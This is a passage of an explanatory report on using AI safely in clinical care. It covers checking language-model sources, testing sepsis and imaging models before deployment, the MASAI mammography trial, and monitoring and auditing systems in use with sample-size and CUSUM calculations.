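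The experiment assumed that a system could identify its own harmful predictions, which real language models do less well. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) cites evidence that models with high diagnostic accuracy don't necessarily abstain when they should, and often commit to an answer even when abstaining is an option. It also distinguishes asking for more information about the patient from handing the case to a clinician. If a man has chest pain and his notes contain no troponin result, asking for the test is more useful than simply declining to answer.

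### Who gives the first opinion

Doctors who make a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer have something to compare it with. In the skin study by Xu and colleagues, primary care doctors deferred to the AI less when they worked in this order, but were no more accurate. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Doctors and AI together did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

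Software can also make suggestions while the doctor is still questioning the patient and forming an opinion. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested this and reports a sign of over-reliance.

Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's may have the opposite drawback of making people slow to change their own. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 37.0% of the answers right unaided and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answers, although they had been told that the AI was right about 76% of the time. If it was that accurate on these questions, they would have got about 76% right by always copying it.

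The AI's opinion should be independent of the doctor's, too. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that giving a model the clinician's view can steer it toward either kind of recommendation. Under the study's instructions, the model had to ask whether the clinician wanted to share her assessment before it began. If she didn't, it analysed the case alone and listed the evidence for and against each diagnosis. A doctor who wants an independent opinion should therefore give the model the findings but not her own diagnosis, which may mean deleting it from the notes she pastes in.

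*Calibrating Reliance*, by Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, describes second opinions as a widely proposed role for AI in diagnosis. In one version, the AI works as a second reader that alerts the clinician only when it disagrees with the answer she has recorded. In the invented example, the clinician was right in 810 of 1,000 cases and the AI in 900. They initially disagreed in 210 cases, and the AI was right in 150 of those. If she spends five minutes on each disagreement, the extra work takes 17.5 hours, compared with 83 hours for rechecking every case. But the AI doesn't flag the 40 cases in which both made the same mistake. She also has to read every case herself first, so the method can improve her accuracy but can't save her time.

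### Asking for the case against the answer

A doctor can ask a language model for the strongest argument against its own diagnosis. In the case of the woman with a lump in her chest wall, this might have reminded the readers who accepted the diagnosis of synovial sarcoma that other tumours can look the same on a scan.

However, a model can also generate a fluent argument against a right answer. The same invented clinician accepts 95% of the AI's right answers and corrects 40% of its wrong ones, for an accuracy of 89.5%. If counter-arguments make her more sceptical of everything, so that she accepts 90% of right answers and corrects 50% of wrong ones, her accuracy falls to 86%. While accepting 90% of right answers, she would have to correct 85% of wrong ones to get back to 89.5%.

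The request is safer if it produces something the clinician can check. If she asks "Which finding would rule this diagnosis out?", she can look for that finding in the scan or the laboratory report, and the result doesn't depend on how well the model argues. This takes her a minute of reading, plus the time needed for the check. Some researchers would show counter-arguments only when a doctor seems to trust the AI too much, which would prevent some needless doubts about correct answers.

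### Checking a language model's sources

The three checks that Ashoo describes find different mistakes. Suppose a model recommends a blood thinner for an 82-year-old woman and cites a trial. Her doctor first finds the trial and confirms that it reported fewer strokes. The doctor then reads the methods and learns that the trial excluded people with severe kidney disease, which the model didn't mention. The patient's kidneys are healthy, so the result may still apply. But she had a bleeding ulcer last month, so the doctor has to judge whether preventing a stroke is worth the risk of another bleed.

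The first check, whether a source exists and contains the claim, also gives a clue to whether the answer is right. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 answered 159 of 203 orthopaedic exam questions correctly. The study checked the references for all 44 wrong answers and 44 of the right ones, and found fabricated or misrepresented references in 50% of the wrong answers and 15.9% of the right ones. The combined rate was 33%, but the sample overrepresented wrong answers. Weighted to the whole exam, the rate is about 23%.

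By the same figures, one of these answers has a 22% chance of being wrong before a doctor checks its references. If she finds a bad reference, the chance rises to 47%, which is a strong reason to look further. If the references are sound, it falls only to 14%, so she should be only mildly reassured.

*Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (Liang, Sheffield and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a source supports what a model says about it. GPT-5 and two older models read 97 reports of clinical trials and assessed each trial's risk of bias, the risk that flaws in its design or conduct had distorted its results. For every judgement, a search program retrieved five passages from the report, and GPT-5 decided whether they supported the model's answer and explanation. The passages supported only 60% to 65% of the judgements. When the ratings were reduced to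 two categories, GPT-5's overall verdicts on the trials all agreed with those of human reviewers, but the passages supported only about 63% of GPT-5's verdicts.

Ashoo cites these rates as a sign that conclusions from such models need considerable validation. They show that a right answer can come with an explanation that its source doesn't support, but not that models made up a third of what they wrote. The supporting text may have been elsewhere in the report, and support rose when the program retrieved more passages. GPT-5 also judged all three models' work, including its own. Assessing a trial's methods is a different task from advising on a patient, so the rates may not apply to clinical answers. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* reports that 30% of the statements by a much older model, GPT-4 with retrieval, were unsupported. The tasks differ too much to conclude from the similar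 figures that models haven't improved.

Much less is known about the third check, whether the conclusion follows for this patient. Ashoo notes that there is little direct evidence on how well physicians spot a wrong conclusion when every citation is accurate.

### When checking takes as long as doing the work

A check saves no time if it is as long as the work it replaces. Let r be the time to read the AI's answer, k the time to check it, u the time to do the work unaided, and e the share of answers that fail the check and have to be redone. The average time with the AI is r + k + e·u, so the AI saves time only if

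r + k < (1 − e)·u

Suppose a doctor could answer a question unaided in 20 minutes, and a quarter of the AI's answers fail her check. Reading and checking must then take less than 15 minutes. These are invented times for an answer with four citations:

| Task | Check everything | Check only the claim that decides the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Read the answer | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Find the sources | 4 minutes | 1 minute |
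| Read them for errors of interpretation | 12 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Decide whether the conclusion fits the patient | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Redo the failures (average) | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Total | 26 minutes | 14 minutes |

The full check takes longer than working unaided, but it could still be worthwhile if it improves the decision. The shorter check saves six minutes but will miss any errors in the other three citations. It would probably also find fewer failures in practice, which would make it look even faster.

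Real checks can be much slower. Clinical Trials Arena reports that a well-trained clinician took an average of 92 minutes to label the errors in one AI-generated summary, though labelling for research is more exhaustive than checking in a clinic would be. Doctors can also take longer with an AI even when nobody requires them to check it. *AI Consilium* reports that in the randomized trial where GPT-4 modestly improved care decisions, the physicians who used it also needed more time.

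Software can do part of the checking. Liang and colleagues' procedure took 50 to 158 seconds per trial report, and they suggest sending only unsupported or contradicted claims to an expert. Shared errors limit this method, as they do the traffic light. However, the software also quotes the source word for word, and a doctor can compare the quotation with the claim in a few seconds.

### Ranking the methods

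This ranking puts evidence from clinicians above evidence from lay people, and better decisions above changes in how often people defer:

| Rank | Method | Best evidence | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warnings about particular answers | One randomized trial with physicians, using planted errors | Seconds to read, longer to act on |
| 2 | Withholding doubtful answers | An experiment with clinicians that found less harm overall but more undertreatment | Unaided work on every withheld case |
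| 3 | Diagnosing before seeing the AI's answer | Randomized comparisons with doctors, who deferred less but were no more accurate than in the other order | The full time of an unaided diagnosis |
| 4 | Showing accuracy on similar cases | A randomized experiment with lay people predicting incomes | Seconds to read, much more to prepare |
| 5 | Checking sources | Measured rates of bad references and unsupported claims, but no test of whether checking improves decisions | Minutes for one claim, possibly more than unaided work for a whole answer |
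| 6 | Asking for the case against the answer | Mainly argument | A minute or more, plus any check it prompts |

In this report, the case for using AI as a second reader that flags only disagreements also rests on argument, because the trial by Everett and colleagues tested AI as a second opinion but not that rule. The case for checking only the claim that decides the treatment rests on argument too. A hospital could test either method cheaply by having clinicians work through old cases with known outcomes, some with the method and some without, and recording both time and errors.

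## What should be tested before a system is used on patients?

A hospital can learn a good deal about a system before anyone acts on its output. The tests form a ladder, on which each rung costs more than the one below and settles a doubt that the lower rung leaves open:

| Rung | What a good result rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: a fixed public set of questions or images | The system can't do the task at all | It may have memorised the answers or learned quirks of the test set |
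| Retrospective test elsewhere: old records from hospitals that didn't supply the training data | It works only on its makers' data | This hospital may differ from those |
| Local validation: this hospital's own past patients | It fails on these patients, scanners and records | Live data may arrive late or incomplete |
| Silent running: live patients, with output that nobody acts on | It fails on live data or would raise more alerts than staff can handle | Clinicians may ignore it or follow its errors |
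| Controlled trial on patients' outcomes | Using it makes patients worse off than usual care, within the trial's margin of error | Other hospitals and later versions may get other results |

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without validating them on their own patients.

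### One sepsis model at many hospitals

Epic, which supplies electronic health records, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%) but caught only 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (33%). Doctors would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

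Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives two reasons for the lower accuracy of Epic's model. Epic used billing codes to identify patients with sepsis, and hospitals bill differently. It also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, which is of little use for the cases they miss.

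Timing can inflate accuracy in another way. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) describes a later study of 77,000 Michigan patients, in which the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when researchers counted its scores from the whole hospital stay. But late in a stay, the record contains tests and treatments that doctors ordered because they already suspected sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists an AUC of only 0.62 for the same study, equivalent to ranking patients correctly 62% of the time.

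Patel and colleagues pooled three studies of the first model and got an AUC of 0.65. Across nine hospitals in one of those studies, the AUC ranged from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72, still below the bottom of Epic's range. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A good result at one hospital is therefore weak evidence that the model will work at a nearby cancer centre. Epic's tools for predicting readmission and the end of life also fell short of the company's figures.

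Epic's reply, which Vaidya reports, was that these studies mostly covered its first-generation models, and that it too advises customers to validate locally. This is fair as far as the current sepsis model goes. Epic released that version in 2022, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, all of which had done so:

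| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases (scale 0–100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis patients excluded for lack of a usable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site, and it kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had acted. But if Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, the new version would have caught fewer than 60% of the cases there.

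The model can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, and 30% of Michigan's sepsis patients met the criteria before they had one. The 60% applies only to the other 70% of patients, so the model would have warned doctors about roughly 42% of all sepsis patients there (0.6 × 0.7). More than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025.

### Running the system silently

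The alerts in that study were live, which could have made the model look better than it was. The study's definition of sepsis required both a culture and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order them. A false alarm could therefore help make a patient count as a correctly predicted case. Wong and colleagues think the effect was small, because sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived.

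Running a system silently before using it on patients avoids the problem. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the same version of the model on 198,494 encounters at nine Massachusetts hospitals before deciding whether to use it. The software scored every adult inpatient every 15 minutes and stored the scores where clinicians couldn't see them.

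The overall AUC was 0.89, but among patients admitted through the emergency department it was 0.75. About two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and only 0.3% of those patients had sepsis. Much of the overall figure probably came from ranking very sick people above people with minor complaints, which a triage nurse can do without software. The AUC also depended on the definition of sepsis. For the same scores, it was 0.94 under the definition that US hospitals use for quality reporting and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance.

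A hospital can also use a silent run to count alerts before any reach the staff. At a threshold that caught 82% of sepsis cases, the model would have flagged 19% of patients without sepsis. In total, it would have flagged about 42,000 patients in five and a half months, or 250 a day across the nine hospitals, and about 29 of those 250 would have had sepsis. Managers can use these figures to decide whether they have enough nurses to respond, but not to learn how the nurses would respond. Staff may stop using even a sound system, as they did with SHAKED.

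### A trial on patients' outcomes

Sweden's MASAI trial put AI through the highest level of testing. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish screening. In the trial, commercial software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. Mammograms with scores of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those with a score of 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Radiologists can use the score and marks to decide where to look, but can't see from them why the software marked an area.

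*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The main outcome was interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds, or within two years of the last round, and were either missed at screening or not yet visible.

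| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the upper limit of 1.18 is just inside that margin. The trial therefore showed that the rate was not unacceptably higher with AI. Because the data are also compatible with no change or a modest rise, they do not establish the headline's claim that AI "cuts" interval cancers by 12%.

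The higher sensitivity is better established (p = 0.031). Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Together with the sensitivities, these counts imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. So radiologists with AI found about 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer turned up later. Some of the extra cancers were presumably slower-growing and would have surfaced after the two years, and finding those early may save lives. Others might never have caused harm. Telling the two kinds apart would take longer follow-up, including of deaths.

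Even so, this is a strong case for trusting a system on outcomes. Radiologists did 44% less reading, women had no more false alarms, and nobody needed to know how the software arrived at its scores. But the trial tested the software together with the sorting rule and Swedish radiologists, and the comparison would be different in a country where one radiologist reads each mammogram. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says that regions mainly have to connect the software to their existing computer systems, and calls this a low bar. The sepsis results suggest adding a local check of how many women get a score of 10 and how many of them have cancer.

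### Shortcuts in image models

A system can do well on the first two rungs by using a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the test data but has no sound medical connection with it. A well-known example involves pneumothorax, in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) reports that most of the pneumothorax X-rays in a large public collection show a drain. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) reports that a classifier trained on that collection had an AUC of 0.94 on images with drains and 0.77 on images without. The classifier was therefore more accurate for patients who had already been treated than for those who might still need treatment.

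An overall figure can hide this. Suppose 630 of 1,000 patients with a pneumothorax have been treated with a drain, and a classifier detects 95% of those cases but only 60% of the other 370 (both detection rates are invented). Its overall sensitivity is 82%, but it misses 148 of the 370 untreated patients.

The first way to look for shortcuts is to split the results by hospital, scanner, patient group and any suspect object in the image. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, did this for six newer models, and all six did worse on images without drains. Pedersen and colleagues then built a new classifier on one of the six, MedCLIP, and found a much smaller gap (0.840 with drains, 0.812 without). But software had produced some of their drain labels, and three of the five images they inspected contained a drain but were labelled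 as having none. Their test set also included only four patients with a pneumothorax for one scanner manufacturer, too few to draw conclusions about that manufacturer's scanners.

Results should also be split by diagnosis. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* compared one product's readings with CT scans at hospitals in two countries. The product was good at finding pneumothorax and fractures but worse at finding subtle or diffuse abnormalities, and its results varied between hospitals. Comparisons between patient groups should also account for which findings each group has. If older patients have more of the subtle findings, a model will look biased against them even if it handles each finding the same way at every age. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) therefore compares groups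 with the same mix of findings.

Splitting the results reveals only shortcuts that somebody has thought of. A second method is to remove the part of the image that should matter. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to detect five conditions on chest X-rays, then tested them on images with the lungs blanked out and on images that showed only the lungs. For all five conditions, the classifiers did better on the images without lungs than on those with only lungs. That is alarming for pneumonia, which is a disease of the lungs. It is less alarming for an enlarged heart, which is still visible when the lungs are blanked out, or for fluid around the lungs, which can extend past the mask. The researchers therefore also had a radiology resident read masked images, to find out what a person could still diagnose from them.

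The third method is to add an abnormality to an image and see which other predictions change. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *RoentMod*, used an image generator to add one abnormality to normal X-rays. In every model they tested, predictions for unrelated conditions also went up. In the least affected model, adding a lung mass raised predictions for other conditions by 20 to 58 percentile points. The generator was partly responsible, because for most conditions it also unintentionally enlarged the heart in 35% to 50% of images, and a model that reported an enlarged heart in those images was right. But the enlarged hearts can't explain why adding fluid to the lungs changed the prediction for a hernia.

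### Language models on real records

Exam scores are a poor guide to practice because an exam question supplies the facts that matter, leaves out most of those that don't, and lists the right answer among the options, while a patient's record does none of this. Jiang and colleagues cite work by Alaa and colleagues in which a leading model's success on exam questions only weakly predicted its success on real cases. The ranking of models could also change when the cases came from health records. Ren and colleagues also found a pronounced gap between exam performance and accuracy on real clinical decisions, using MR-Bench, a test they built from hospital data.

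Two 2026 studies in the review by Jiang and colleagues suggest where models are weakest. One gave 21 leading models 29 cases in stages. The models did best at the final diagnosis and worst at the start, where they tended to settle on one disease when several were still possible. The other study used a checklist for each of five deliberately difficult scenarios, which is a very small number. The models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of those critical to safety. An average over the whole checklist would have hidden this difference.

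Models can also perform well on real patients. In another study in the review, a model gave second opinions on emergency patients at a teaching hospital and matched or exceeded physicians at text-based triage and reasoning under uncertainty. However, it worked only from text, so it could not see whether a patient looked grey.

A hospital can run its own tests on old records with the names removed. Here is how they might look for the woman on metformin whose eGFR is 22:

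| Test | What the hospital does | What a safe model does |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Submits the same record five times | Advises stopping metformin every time |
| Rewording | Writes "estimated filtration rate" for "eGFR" | Gives the same advice |
| Missing data | Deletes the kidney result | Asks for it, or says that the advice depends on it |
| Outdated data | Adds an eGFR of 65 from three years ago | Uses the recent result |
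| False premise | Adds "kidney function normal" to a colleague's note | Points out the contradiction |

These tests resemble the ones for faithful reasoning, but here the question is whether the advice is safe, whatever produced it.

Repeated runs matter because a single run can't distinguish between two different kinds of model. Suppose two models each get 90 of 100 records right, but one always fails on the same ten, while the other has a 90% chance of being right on any record on each run. Over five runs, the second model will get only about 59 records right every time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Staff can learn which kinds of record the first model gets wrong, but the second may fail on any patient. Rewording exposes a similar instability, as it did in the models Bolla and colleagues tested.

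The effect of a false premise depends on who appears to state it. When Linzmayer and Elhadad attributed a planted false assertion to an authority, GPT-5.4's rate of choosing the wrong option rose by 71 percentage points. It rose by 53 points when no source was given, and by only 4 when the source was the patient. A hospital that tests false statements only in the patient's words would therefore greatly underestimate how easily the model can be misled. Smaller models can do worse; DeepSeek-R1-14B's accuracy fell from 47% to 13% when the false assertion was added.

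### How many cases are enough?

Suppose a hospital tests an image classifier on 50 of its own patients who have a disease, and the classifier detects it in 45. The measured sensitivity is 90%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%. The classifier could be missing one patient in five or one in 25. If it detected the disease in 450 of 500 patients, the interval would narrow to about 87% to 92%.

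How precisely a hospital can estimate a system's sensitivity depends on how many patients in the test have the disease. If 4% of patients have it, the hospital needs about 1,250 records to get 50 cases, and at 1% it needs 5,000. To estimate a sensitivity of around 90% to within 5 percentage points either way, it needs about 140 cases (1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05²). It also needs enough cases in each subgroup it wants to check.

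Detecting rare but serious errors takes larger samples. Suppose reviewers check 300 of a language model's answers and find no dangerous one. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the test can rule out rates much above 1%, but not 1% itself. In a hospital that uses the model for 10,000 patients a year, that could still mean 100 dangerous answers. As a rule of thumb, after n cases without an error, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n, so bringing it down to one in 1,000 takes 3,000 error-free cases. The cases have to come from different patients, because running 60 records five times each gives 300 answers but covers only 60 patients.

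### Questions for a vendor or a hospital committee

TRIPOD+AI, the current reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, covers several of the questions below. Both of the 2026 sepsis studies followed it, and a clinician can ask whether the vendor's report follows it too.

1. Which hospitals and patients does the accuracy figure come from, and what was the result at the worst hospital? The first sepsis model's AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 within one network. TRIPOD+AI asks for a description of the patients and settings.
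2. How did you define the disease, and did you count predictions made after doctors had begun to act? Epic's first model relied on billing codes and the time of treatment. TRIPOD+AI asks how and when the researchers assessed the outcome.
3. Who chose the alert threshold, on whose patients, and how many of ours would get no score at all? The right threshold was 14 at one hospital and 37 at another.
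4. How well does it find patients whom nobody has treated yet, and what are the results for each scanner, diagnosis and patient group? The pneumothorax classifier did best on patients who already had drains.
5. How many of our own patients with the disease did you test it on, and what is the confidence interval? Finding 45 out of 50 is compatible with missing one in five. TRIPOD+AI asks researchers to explain their sample size.
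6. If it is a language model, what does it do with our records when a result is missing or a colleague's note is wrong? GPT-5.4 often followed a false statement from an apparent authority.
7. How many alerts a day did it produce when it ran silently here? The Massachusetts hospitals would have had about 250 flagged patients a day.
8. Has a trial compared patients' outcomes with and without it, and did that trial use this version in the way we plan to? MASAI tested one way of sharing the reading between software and radiologists, against double reading.

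## How should a system in use be monitored and audited?

A system can pass every test before launch and still fail a year later because of drift, a change in its performance over time as patients, practice, data or the software change. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* describes a COVID-19 model whose AUC was about 0.70 over 19 weeks of use but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 during that period. Some of that movement may have been chance, so a hospital needs a way to distinguish chance variation from a real decline.

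### Why a tested system can fail later

The Mayo Clinic runs 17 of its own radiology algorithms, for a total of more than 10,000 runs a week. Its monitoring showed that weekly runs of one algorithm, which traces nerve fibres on MRI scans, dropped to zero after somebody changed the description attached to the relevant images. The routing software no longer recognised them. It also showed that another algorithm, which outlines the prostate for radiotherapy, stopped receiving images when the computer architecture changed (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026, *State of the AI*).

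An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck kept crashing, but staff reported the crashes one at a time and didn't see a pattern. The annual review traced the crashes to the large images and thin slices that new CT scanners often produced. When the algorithm crashed, specialists had to draw the outline from scratch, which raised the median turnaround from 19 minutes to 44.

Unlike a crash, a change in how staff record data can make a system give wrong answers without any visible failure. Suppose a laboratory switches its lactate results from mmol/L to mg/dL, and nobody tells the people who maintain the invented sepsis score. A normal lactate of 1 now appears as 9, which raises the predicted risk for the 70-year-old with a fast heart rate from 25% to 95%. A change in which patients a hospital treats can also make a system less accurate. Epic's first sepsis model was less accurate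 in hospitals with more cancer patients, so opening a cancer ward could have suddenly made its predictions worse.

Vendors also change the software. Canvas Medical tested seven versions of Hyperscribe, its tool for turning recorded consultations into chart entries, on the same 823 cases. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports that new prompts and data formats left the median score at 83% to 84%, while newer underlying models raised it to about 95%. The company had tested that improvement, but a hospital whose vendor swaps the model without notice could get an equally large change in either direction.

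Changes that the AI itself causes are the hardest to interpret. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) explains that a warning can lead staff to prevent the event it predicted. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would deteriorate without extra care. Staff treat all 100 and prevent 20 of the 30 deteriorations. Because the warnings helped, the records show only ten deteriorations among the 100 flagged patients, and the model's positive predictive value appears to have fallen from 30% to 10%. If the developers retrain the model on those records, it will learn that such patients are fairly safe, just as the pneumonia models did with asthma patients.

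Withholding extra care from some flagged patients would reveal the true rate but is often unethical. For imaging, a hospital can have a language model extract diagnoses from radiologists' reports and compare them with the classifier's labels. The extracted diagnoses may be wrong, though, and a radiologist who saw the classifier's label before writing the report may have copied its mistake.

### How many hospitals monitor their AI

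*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports on a federal survey of US hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024. Of these hospitals, 79% had evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after launch, but only 58% had done so for all or most of them. Another 18% of respondents didn't know. These figures are self-reported, and a hospital that looked at its results once could presumably answer yes.

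Language models have since given hospitals much more to monitor. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that by 2025, 77% of US hospitals used generative AI and 73% used it to document consultations, but it gives no figure for monitoring. Hospitals cannot rely on vendors to do this monitoring. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

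### The steps of an audit

Suppose a hospital uses an AI scribe, software that listens to consultations and drafts the notes, to write 2,000 notes a week. The audit starts with a log that stores, for every note, the transcript, the draft, the version of the model and its instructions, and what the clinician did with the draft. Without the version, nobody can tell whether a run of errors began with an update.

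Duke University Health System keeps a log of this kind for Scout, a language model that answers questions about a patient's record and links each claim to its source. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 80,465 logged tasks from 2,635 users over 11 months. When a defect is found, the team can use the log to find the users it may have affected.

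The department then draws a random sample, say 50 notes a week, which must include notes that nobody questioned. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that when software reports chest X-rays as normal without a radiologist, radiologists should read a random selection of those films, because otherwise the usual audits of disagreements between readers cannot take place.

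Reviewers should form their own opinion before they see the AI's. With an image classifier, the hospital can hide the label. With an AI-drafted note, the reviewer can read the transcript first, list what the note should contain, and then open the draft. The transcript is also safer to check against than another clinician's note. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared 98 clinician-written reference notes with their transcripts and, using a strict standard, found at least one material discrepancy in every note.

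Reviewers also need to agree on what counts as an error. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts but reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's flags were meaningful.

Alongside the random sample, the department should review extra notes from high-risk situations, such as new prescriptions, and notes that clinicians rewrote. It must keep these extra notes separate from the random sample when it calculates the error rate. Suppose 200 of the week's 2,000 notes are high-risk and 20% of those contain an error, compared with 2% of the other 1,800. The true rate is 3.8%. An auditor who reviews 50 of each kind will find about 11 errors in 100 notes and may report 11%. Weighting each group's error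 rate by its share of all notes (0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2%) gives the correct 3.8%.

### Rerunning the same cases after every update

A hospital should also keep a fixed set of cases with agreed answers and rerun it after every update, as well as monthly in case the vendor has made an unannounced change. Duke added two such tests after its team found that a search could fail midway, leaving Scout to write its answer without evidence. The tests now run before every deployment to confirm that Scout can't generate an answer without supporting evidence.

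Even small updates need testing, because changes that look sensible can do harm. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had a model extract the facts from each transcript before writing the note. Across 25 notes, major hallucinations rose from 4 with an earlier prompt to 25, and major omissions rose from 24 to 47.

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) proposes an alert when results on fixed cases differ from the baseline by more than 5%. The rule was written for AI systems that grade other AI systems, but a hospital could apply it to a scribe. On a set of 40 cases, three changed results would trigger the alert, and a language model can change that many answers from one run to the next. Running each case several times before and after the update makes false alarms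 less likely.

Building a good set of test cases takes much more effort than reusing it. For Hyperscribe, 20 clinicians spent 919 hours writing and validating the scoring criteria, while each new version cost about $3,600 to test. But fixed cases can't show how the system handles this year's patients, and once a team has revised its prompts to do well on them, a good score means less. Some cases should be withheld from the team until the final decision to release an update.

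### Deciding in advance when to stop

After months of work on a new system, people will be tempted to explain away a bad result. The hospital should therefore write down its limits before the first audit. For the invented scribe, they might look like this:

| Result | What happens |
|---|---|
| Notes per day fall by half | The computing department investigates that day |
| 13 or more errors in 390 randomly reviewed notes | The department restricts the scribe to simple visits and looks for the cause |
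| A new dangerous error on the fixed cases after an update | The hospital goes back to the previous version |
| An error that seriously harms a patient | The hospital suspends the scribe for that kind of visit |

A Canadian imaging platform uses a similar sequence. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) explains that when an algorithm breaches a limit, the platform tests it again in silent mode and returns to an earlier version if the problem persists. Before switching off an AI system, a hospital should check what will replace it, because, as Abou Mrad and colleagues point out, disabling a system that blocks unsafe outputs or routes urgent cases may remove a safeguard.

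### How many outputs to review

The limit of 13 errors in the table comes from a standard calculation. Suppose the hospital expects errors in 2% of notes and wants to know if the rate has risen to 4%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The number of notes it must review is

n = (1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.04 × 0.96))² / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 390

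The figures 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to the 5% and the 80%. At 50 notes a week, the review takes about eight weeks. Reviewers would expect about 8 errors if the rate were still 2% and about 16 if it had doubled, so the alarm goes off at 13. In those eight weeks the scribe would have written 16,000 notes, and if the rate had doubled, about 320 more of them would contain errors than at the old rate. Larger increases can be detected sooner, and a rise from 2% to 10% takes only about 40 notes, less than a week's sample.

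Waiting eight weeks for a single result is wasteful, but testing the running total every week raises the chance of a false alarm well above 5%. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart avoids this problem. To detect a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4%, the chart starts at zero, adds 0.69 for each note with an error and subtracts 0.02 for each note without one, never going below zero. It therefore takes about 34 error-free notes to cancel one error. If errors come more often than that, the total rises until it crosses a limit, which the hospital sets according to how often it can tolerate a false alarm. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose such charts for tracking how often clinicians disagree with an AI grader.

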